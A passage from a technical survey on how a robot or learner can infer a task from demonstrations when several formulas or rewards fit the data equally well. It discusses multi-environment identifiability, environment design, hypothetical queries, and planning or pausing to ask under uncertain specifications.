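Here ε̂ measures how far the demonstrators are from optimal under the learned reward, D is the largest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible, θ_max is the largest angle between the environments, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. More demonstrations can reduce ε̂, but they don't affect the second term, which depends only on the range of possible rewards and the difference between the environments.

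Demonstrations from two environments can remove that limit. If θ is the second-smallest angle between them, the learned reward has a loss of at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ/2))

under any transition probabilities. At 90 degrees, sin²(θ/2) is 0.5. At 10 degrees it is 0.0076, which makes the bound about 66 times larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the constants are also often large, so a useful guarantee may require very accurate learning.

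Earlier work had shown that two environments suffice if the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly and the environments differ in the right way, even slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which a slight difference is not enough. It has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The agent's actions have no effect in one training environment and almost none in the other. The demonstrators therefore act almost at random, and the exact opposite of the true reward explains their behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, an agent with the opposite reward tends to leave it. Its total reward is about 4.8 below the best possible, in a setting where each step earns at most 1.

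These theorems assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, which rules out ambiguities like the one between A and B. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its bound on the loss in a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second covers aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no training environment reveals, including rewards in states that were unreachable in training. More demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce this second term.

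### Verdicts on newly feasible traces

Temporal formulas have a simpler counterpart to these results. Let t be a finite trace that is feasible in the new environment but was not in the old one, and let χ be a formula that describes t exactly, label by label. For any formula φ that fits the old data,

φ ∨ χ accepts t, and φ ∧ ¬χ rejects t.

Both formulas are equivalent to φ in the old environment, because χ is false on every trace that was feasible there. The old data are therefore compatible with either verdict on t. If k finite traces become feasible, the old data are compatible with all 2ᵏ combinations of verdicts on them.

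A learner still accepts or rejects t. If it prefers short formulas, the shortest formula determines which, and its length may have nothing to do with the task. In the building with the side door, the learner picks F d because it is three symbols shorter than the formula that includes the parcel, so it accepts an empty-handed delivery.

Formulas do have an advantage over rewards when only the probabilities change. In a finite MDP, formulas that were equivalent on a floor with a 50% chance of leaving are still equivalent when that chance is 49%. A wrong verdict on one trace also changes the probability of success by at most the probability of that trace, by the loss bound in the previous section. The effect of a wrong reward has no such limit unless the learner knows how large rewards can be.

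### Experiments in unfamiliar environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their predictions in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. The learner saw one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind, with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. They then trained agents on the learned reward in a south wind, and in still air with the effects of the actions swapped. Stronger winds in training increased the angle between the two training environments, and the learned rewards transferred better to both tests, as predicted.

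Fu and colleagues report that rewards learned with their state-only restriction still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in environments with significantly different dynamics, where methods that ignored shaping failed.

Villin and colleagues ran a larger comparison on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from simulated experts, and the researchers then measured its worst loss over 1,000 environments it had never seen. In the "uniform" sets of ten training environments, rewards transferred poorly between every pair. The "arbitrary" sets contained some environments that were similar to each other and some that were very different from the rest.

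| Method | Worst loss × 100, uniform set | Worst loss × 100, arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert's behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learn a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Learn a reward from all ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn a reward, choosing the most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With only one training environment, a learned reward transferred worse than copied behaviour in both columns, although better transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward. Demonstrations from several environments helped a lot in the uniform sets, but they helped little in the arbitrary sets unless the learner could choose the environment for the next demonstration. Villin and colleagues also tested their method on 100 random mazes, but they measured its loss on the same mazes from which the learner could request demonstrations,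 so that test is weaker evidence of how the method performs in unfamiliar environments.

Littman and colleagues used the same written formula on two grids of 25 cells. The agent had to reach a red cell without touching blue, and then reach a green cell. In the second grid, blue cells formed a partial barrier between red and green. The agent went around the barrier to reach red, then straight through it to reach green, because the formula prohibits blue only until the agent reaches red. If a learner had inferred the task from a grid with no blue cells between red and green, its data would have fitted a permanent ban on blue equally well.

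*RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton to reward an agent for completing subgoals, and reports that this agent can then serve as a teacher for efficient learning in new or larger environments "with the same subgoal logic". Requiring the same logic means assuming that the automaton is still right for the new environment, so faster learning there is not evidence that an automaton inferred in one environment specifies the right task in another.

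Roy and Huang evaluated each learned formula only in the environment where it was learned, so they did not measure how many of the 50 formulas that differed from their targets would fail in a different layout. Moving formulas between their two DoorKey grids would be easy but not a demanding test, because the goal is behind a locked door in both. A grid where the door is already open would distinguish "reach the goal" from "open the door, then reach the goal".

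## How can the ambiguity be reduced or planned around?

Demonstrations from a second environment can distinguish formulas that demonstrations from the first could not. A learner can also ask people about episodes that no available environment allows, or choose actions that satisfy several candidate formulas at once. These methods may require building work, people's time, computation or longer routes.

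### What a second environment adds

By Roy and Huang's definition, formulas φ and ψ are equivalent in both of two environments E₁ and E₂ exactly when

(L(E₁) ∪ L(E₂)) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅.

Two formulas are equivalent in each of several environments exactly when they agree on every trace that is feasible in at least one of them. For infinite traces with random outcomes, the zero-probability condition must hold in every environment. A new environment helps to separate a pair of formulas only if it adds a trace on which the two disagree. For example, a hundred buildings in which every route to the desk passes the shelf are no better than one such building for telling A ("reach the desk") from B ("collect the parcel, then reach the desk").

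The union leaves out traces that require a combination of changes. Suppose one building adds a side door from S to the desk, and another lets the robot drive from the desk back onto the wet floor. Neither allows the trace "nothing, d, w", but a third building with both changes does. Two formulas can therefore agree in each of the first two buildings but disagree in the third.

### Demonstrations beside an open door

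The union result assumes that the learner is told whether each feasible trace satisfies the specification. Demonstrators only show what they choose to do, so the same new environment can give much stronger evidence for one formula than for another.

Suppose the side door is always open. The robot can now reach the desk in one move through the door, in three moves past the shelf, or in four moves past the shelf and across the wet floor. One successful run through the door rules out B, because the robot arrives without the parcel. A run past the shelf can't rule out A, because it satisfies both formulas.

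It does favour B, though. In the earlier model with β = 3, the probability of each satisfying trace is proportional to exp(−3 × number of moves), so

P(direct | A) = e^(−9) / (e^(−3) + e^(−9) + e^(−12)) ≈ 0.0025

P(direct | B) = e^(−9) / (e^(−9) + e^(−12)) ≈ 0.953.

One run in which the demonstrator declines the door therefore favours B by about 385 to 1. Combined with the earlier prior, which favoured A by 8 to 1 for having fewer symbols, this leaves B ahead by about 48 to 1.

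| Demonstrator | Odds for B over A after one run past the shelf |
|---|---|
| Picks evenly (β = 0) | 1.5 to 1 |
| Saves moves sometimes (β = 1) | 6.4 to 1 |
| Usually saves moves (β = 3) | 385 to 1 |
| Always takes the shortest route (β → ∞) | A is eliminated |

Hurried demonstrators give the most evidence about the parcel here, because going past the shelf takes two extra moves, whereas in the original corridor they gave the least evidence about the wet floor. The figure of 385 depends on the learner being right about how much they hurry, but the refutation of B depends only on the run being a success. If people attempting B fail one time in ten by using the door, a run through it favours A by only 10 to 1.

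A teacher who judges traces would remove the asymmetry, because either accepting or rejecting "nothing, d" eliminates one of the two formulas.

### Identifying a reward from two environments

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar result, but with numbers in place of verdicts. Cao and colleagues proved that one entropy-regularised agent's policy leaves its value function v completely free. If two agents share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors, the reward recovered from each must be the same:

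λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂v₂(s′).

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for the 2n unknown values of v₁ and v₂. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour.

In the corridor example, observing a robot with a second discount factor helps tell two explanations apart. With γ = 0.5, either a penalty of 2.20 for stepping onto the wet floor or a reward of 4.39 for arriving at the desk could explain why the robot took the direct route 90% of the time. A more patient robot with γ = 0.9 would still go direct 90% of the time under the penalty, but only 61% of the time under the arrival reward, because the detour's extra move would reduce the discounted reward less.

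*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for this requirement. The matrix of the equations' coefficients must have rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of independent constraints. This condition is necessary and sufficient, and it extends to three or more agents. If only the discount factor changes, the differences between the actions' transition matrices must together have rank n − 1. In the corridor, n − 1 is 4, but the rank is only 1 because the actions differ only in the hall. Two discount factors can separate the two explanations above, but they can't identify the whole reward.

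Sometimes the ambiguity remains no matter how many agents we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, which changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. If that variable is the weather, for example, an agent might get an extra reward on every sunny day, but since it can't make the sun shine, its choices will never reveal that reward.

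That ambiguity does no harm, and Rolland and colleagues give a second test for such cases. A reward learned from two environments is guaranteed to produce an optimal policy in a third if and only if observing an agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with 400 states and changeable wind, they never identified the reward, but after they had observed four agents in different winds, observing more gave no further information about it, and the learned reward worked under a new wind distribution.

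These tests need accurate transition probabilities and action probabilities in every state. Cao and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can cause large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

### Repeated tasks

If demonstrators always act optimally, their choices show only which option is better, and the learner needs more tasks to find out by how much. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose own preferences stay the same while known task rewards are added to them. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can use each one to halve the range of possible values. For example, to measure how much the person dislikes the wet floor, it offers a known reward for staying there instead of moving to a reference cell. If the person stays for 0.5 but leaves for 0.25, the penalty is between 0.25 and 0.5.

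If preferences are initially known only to lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to determine them to within 0.01. The number of tasks needed doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state at once. This is difficult in practice, since the learner must be able to set up artificial tasks and see complete behaviour in each.

In their other setting, the tasks arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on its centre. Every correction cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and discards one side. With d unknown reward values, the number of corrections is at most

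2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

The corridor has five cells, so using one as a reference leaves d = 4, and the bound for ε = 0.1 is 175. In the worst case, every algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). The person also has to judge every proposal, including the good ones.

The calculation is simpler for formulas. Suppose the learner has a finite list that includes the right formula, and it predicts the verdict on each new trace by majority vote. Each time the person corrects a prediction, the learner removes the formulas that voted for the wrong verdict, which are at least half of those left. Starting with a million formulas, it makes at most 19 wrong predictions, whatever buildings the traces come from. But the list has to include formulas that were equivalent in the first building.

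### Choosing environments for what they reveal

Opening the door helps to tell A from B but makes it harder to learn about the wet floor. A demonstrator with C in mind ("reach the desk and never touch the wet floor") also goes through the door, so ten such runs barely help to tell A from C. Before anyone alters a building, it is therefore worth working out what people would do under each candidate formula.

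The table assumes that demonstrators always take the shortest acceptable route. The last building has a door from S onto the wet floor, and its passage from the hall to the desk is three moves long.

| Building | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | shelf, dry | shelf, dry | shelf, dry | shelf, dry |
| Open door from S to the desk | door | shelf, dry | door | shelf, dry |
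| Door onto the wet floor, longer passage | door, wet | shelf, wet | shelf, dry | shelf, dry |

One run in each altered building identifies which of the four tasks the demonstrators have. Neither building is enough alone.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate this kind of choice for rewards:

1. Sample many rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations so far.
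2. For each available environment, find the policy that does best on average over these rewards.
3. Calculate how much that policy loses, on average, compared with a policy made for each reward separately.
4. Ask for a demonstration in the environment where this loss is greatest, and repeat.

A high loss means that the best behaviour differs between the plausible rewards. The method avoids environments in which no policy can succeed, because every policy does equally badly there and the loss is close to zero. It also ignores uncertainty about places that no sensible policy would visit in any of the environments.

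They first tested it in a maze with three goals and patches of lava, where the learner could move the obstacles. The expert always went to the nearest goal. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, the learner had found all three goals and most of the lava. Repeating one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal every goal and sometimes blocked the expert in.

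The second test used simulated robots and a maze with continuous movement. Each learner received 50 demonstrations, and the researchers tested the learned rewards in ten unseen environments. Scores were scaled from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the expert's performance.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
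| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the environments worked better than using a single environment on all four tasks, but better than picking them at random on only two. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, most of the gain came from having several environments. In Swimmer, directly copying the expert's actions worked best, so changing the environment apparently mattered little.

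Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the computation becomes heavy because the number of policies to optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds. The list of environments is the larger limitation for dynamics ambiguity. If every maze on the list has the same locked door in front of the goal, no choice among them will show whether opening the door is part of the task.

### Asking about traces that cannot happen

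Describing a hypothetical situation takes much less work than adding a door. Someone can ask, "If the robot could reach the desk without the parcel, would that count as a delivery?" A reliable answer distinguishes A from B without any change to the corridor.

Roy and Huang's learner can already do this if it runs without an environment, but many of its questions would then make no sense to a person. For example, a question might describe the robot as being in two separate rooms at once. It is better to restrict questions to traces that fit the meanings of the labels, whether or not the present building allows them. An engineer can do so by adding to the learner's map doors, starting positions and disturbances that the real building lacks.

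One answer shows whether one trace satisfies the specification. It separates A from B because the learner considers only those two formulas. If the learner considers every possible formula, it has to query each new finite trace separately, so it can reduce the number of queries only if the formulas are restricted in advance.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generate questions of this sort for rewards. Their program, ReQueST, learns a model of how the world behaves from random exploration, then uses it to construct imaginary episodes. It searches for episodes where its reward estimates disagree, where the predicted reward is very high or very low, or that are unlike those already shown to the user. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

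In a navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with the competing methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could query the simulated users about dangerous states without sending the agent into them.

It has to balance interest against realism. For each imaginary episode τ, the program maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

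where J measures how useful the question would be, p is the episode's probability under the learned model, and λ sets the weight on realism. With λ = 0, Reddy and colleagues warn, the episodes may be incomprehensible to the user. But a perfect model of the corridor gives an empty-handed delivery a probability of zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. With any positive λ, the program would then never ask the question that separates A from B. Realism should mean fitting a range of plausible buildings, not just the one the model learned from.

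### How reliable are the answers?

Unlike Roy and Huang's simulated teacher, people might judge an impossible trace by whether it could happen instead of whether it would be acceptable. They might also fill in details that the question leaves out. For example, someone asked about a robot that arrives without a parcel may assume that another robot has already brought it.

Showing people the candidate formulas instead seems less effective. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether specifications would always lead a team to win a simple game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured signals and timed events. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, including most of those that would let their team lose. Writing the formulas as indented English or as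 decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This experiment tested whether people can foresee everything a formula allows, which is harder than judging a single trace. It is a good reason to ask people about individual traces instead of asking them to approve the formula F d, although it didn't measure the mistakes people make when judging traces.

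If a learner permanently removes every formula that conflicts with an answer, one wrong answer can remove the right formula. A learner can instead weigh each answer by how reliable the person is. If the person is right nine times out of ten, "no, that would not count" favours B by 9 to 1. A learner that previously favoured A by 8 to 1 would then be almost undecided, favouring B by 9 to 8. Asking again helps if the first answer was a slip, but not if the person will misunderstand the question in the same way.

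### What a preference for simplicity can do

When nobody can alter the environment or answer questions, a learner may still need to return one formula. It can choose one from the equivalence class by preferring short formulas, or specific ones, though the demonstrations provide no evidence for that choice. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it later leads to mistakes in one direction.

Data from other tasks can provide evidence for a prior, unlike a count of symbols. If 90 of 100 past deliveries in buildings with side doors required the parcel, odds of 9 to 1 for B would be reasonable in the corridor.

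Restricting the possible rewards has the same effect as a strong prior. In one test, Rolland and colleagues modeled a company's investment decisions. The matrix had rank 552, but identification required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, the data determined it exactly. That assumption was true because they had built the model that way. If the list omitted a relevant quantity, the method could return a unique but wrong reward.

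### Planning for several formulas at once

If one route satisfies every candidate formula, the robot can take it without determining which formula is correct. In the building with the open side door, going past the shelf and along the dry passage satisfies A, B and C. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives a similar example of laying a table under two candidate formulas, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The robot's best plan is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

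Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give the planner a probability for each formula and consider four aims:

- satisfy the most likely formula
- satisfy as many formulas as possible
- satisfy formulas with the greatest total probability, which they call minimum regret
- do the same after dropping unlikely formulas whose probabilities add up to no more than a chosen risk δ.

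With odds of 8 to 1 for A, the robot can use the side door under the first aim. Under minimum regret, it goes past the shelf if the penalty for extra moves is small enough, because that route satisfies both formulas. If each formula adds its probability to the score when satisfied and subtracts it when violated, the shelf route scores 1 and the door scores 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9. The shelf route takes two extra moves, so it is better if the penalty per move is less than 1/9.

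They tested three of the aims on a robot arm laying a table with eight objects, three of which had to be placed in order because they were stacked. Their 25 candidate formulas came from 30 demonstrations in the earlier table-setting study by Shah, Kamath and colleagues, and the true formula was only the fourth most likely.

| Aim | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders used |
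|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Drop unlikely formulas, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Drop unlikely formulas, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret, all formulas | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula left out an ordering rule, so a planner that relied on it broke that rule in about half of its runs. Keeping just three formulas removed nearly all the violations. The more cautious planners used fewer of the 6,720 valid orders because they followed rules that were not part of the task. The automaton can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, but here many formulas overlapped and it stayed manageable.

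The planner cannot account for a requirement that appears in none of its formulas, such as the parcel if the learner has discarded B. Formulas can also conflict, as "halt after an alarm" and "never halt after an alarm" do. A planner that minimizes regret then satisfies the more probable one, even if wrongly choosing it would be far more serious than wrongly choosing the other.

Requiring the robot to satisfy every formula that fits the data would be no better. Every newly feasible finite trace violates at least one of these formulas, so the robot could not follow any of the new traces, even if a harmless extra cell in the corridor made all its old routes impossible.

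### Guarding against the worst case

Planning by probability requires trustworthy probabilities, and for equivalent formulas they come entirely from the prior. Lazzati and Metelli avoid using probabilities by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that fit the data. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits and treat it as the true one.

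In their example, a program estimates how strongly a person prefers one way of driving down a road to another, using six pieces of feedback. Among the rewards that fit the feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The program gives the midpoint, 0.20, as its estimate, and the true difference was 0.39. The midpoint can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by 1.64.

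The worst-case loss also shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose. If an error of 0.82 is too large, the program needs more feedback. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm has guarantees for this kind of comparison, but the number of samples sufficient for those guarantees grows with the fifth power of the episode length. Other uses need other algorithms.

For A and B beside the open door, the rule treats a failed delivery as worse than two wasted moves, so the robot goes past the shelf however unlikely B is. This works because the list has only two formulas. If the list included every formula that fits the old data, all new traces would have an equally bad worst case, and the rule would not favor any of them.

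### Stopping to ask

The robot can put off a question until the answer matters. It keeps the candidate formulas and, after every label, uses progression to update what each one still requires. It stops and asks before making a move that would leave one candidate impossible to satisfy and another still satisfiable. In the original corridor, it asks in the hall if it is about to step onto the wet floor. Beside the open door, it asks in S if it is about to leave without the parcel. A robot that goes past the shelf and stays dry does not need to ask about A, B or C.

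Such a robot asks only about situations it meets, and the person can look at a real door instead of imagining one. But the robot must keep track of every candidate formula during the task, including any that were equivalent in the first building. Asking is also pointless beside the door if it takes longer than the two moves that would satisfy both candidates.

A simpler trigger is the "out-of-model" verdict that Cimatti and colleagues' monitors return when something happens in the building that the old map rules out. It requires only that map and works even if the right formula is missing from the list. But it would also stop the robot for an extra cell in the hall, and it comes only after the unexpected event. That is too late for the side door, because the first unexpected label is d, which occurs when the robot is already at the desk without the parcel. The engineer therefore has to run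 the check on the planned trace before the robot moves.

Both triggers work only if someone is available to answer and waiting is safe. When an alarm sounds, standing still to wait for an answer counts as halting, which one of the two alarm rules forbids.
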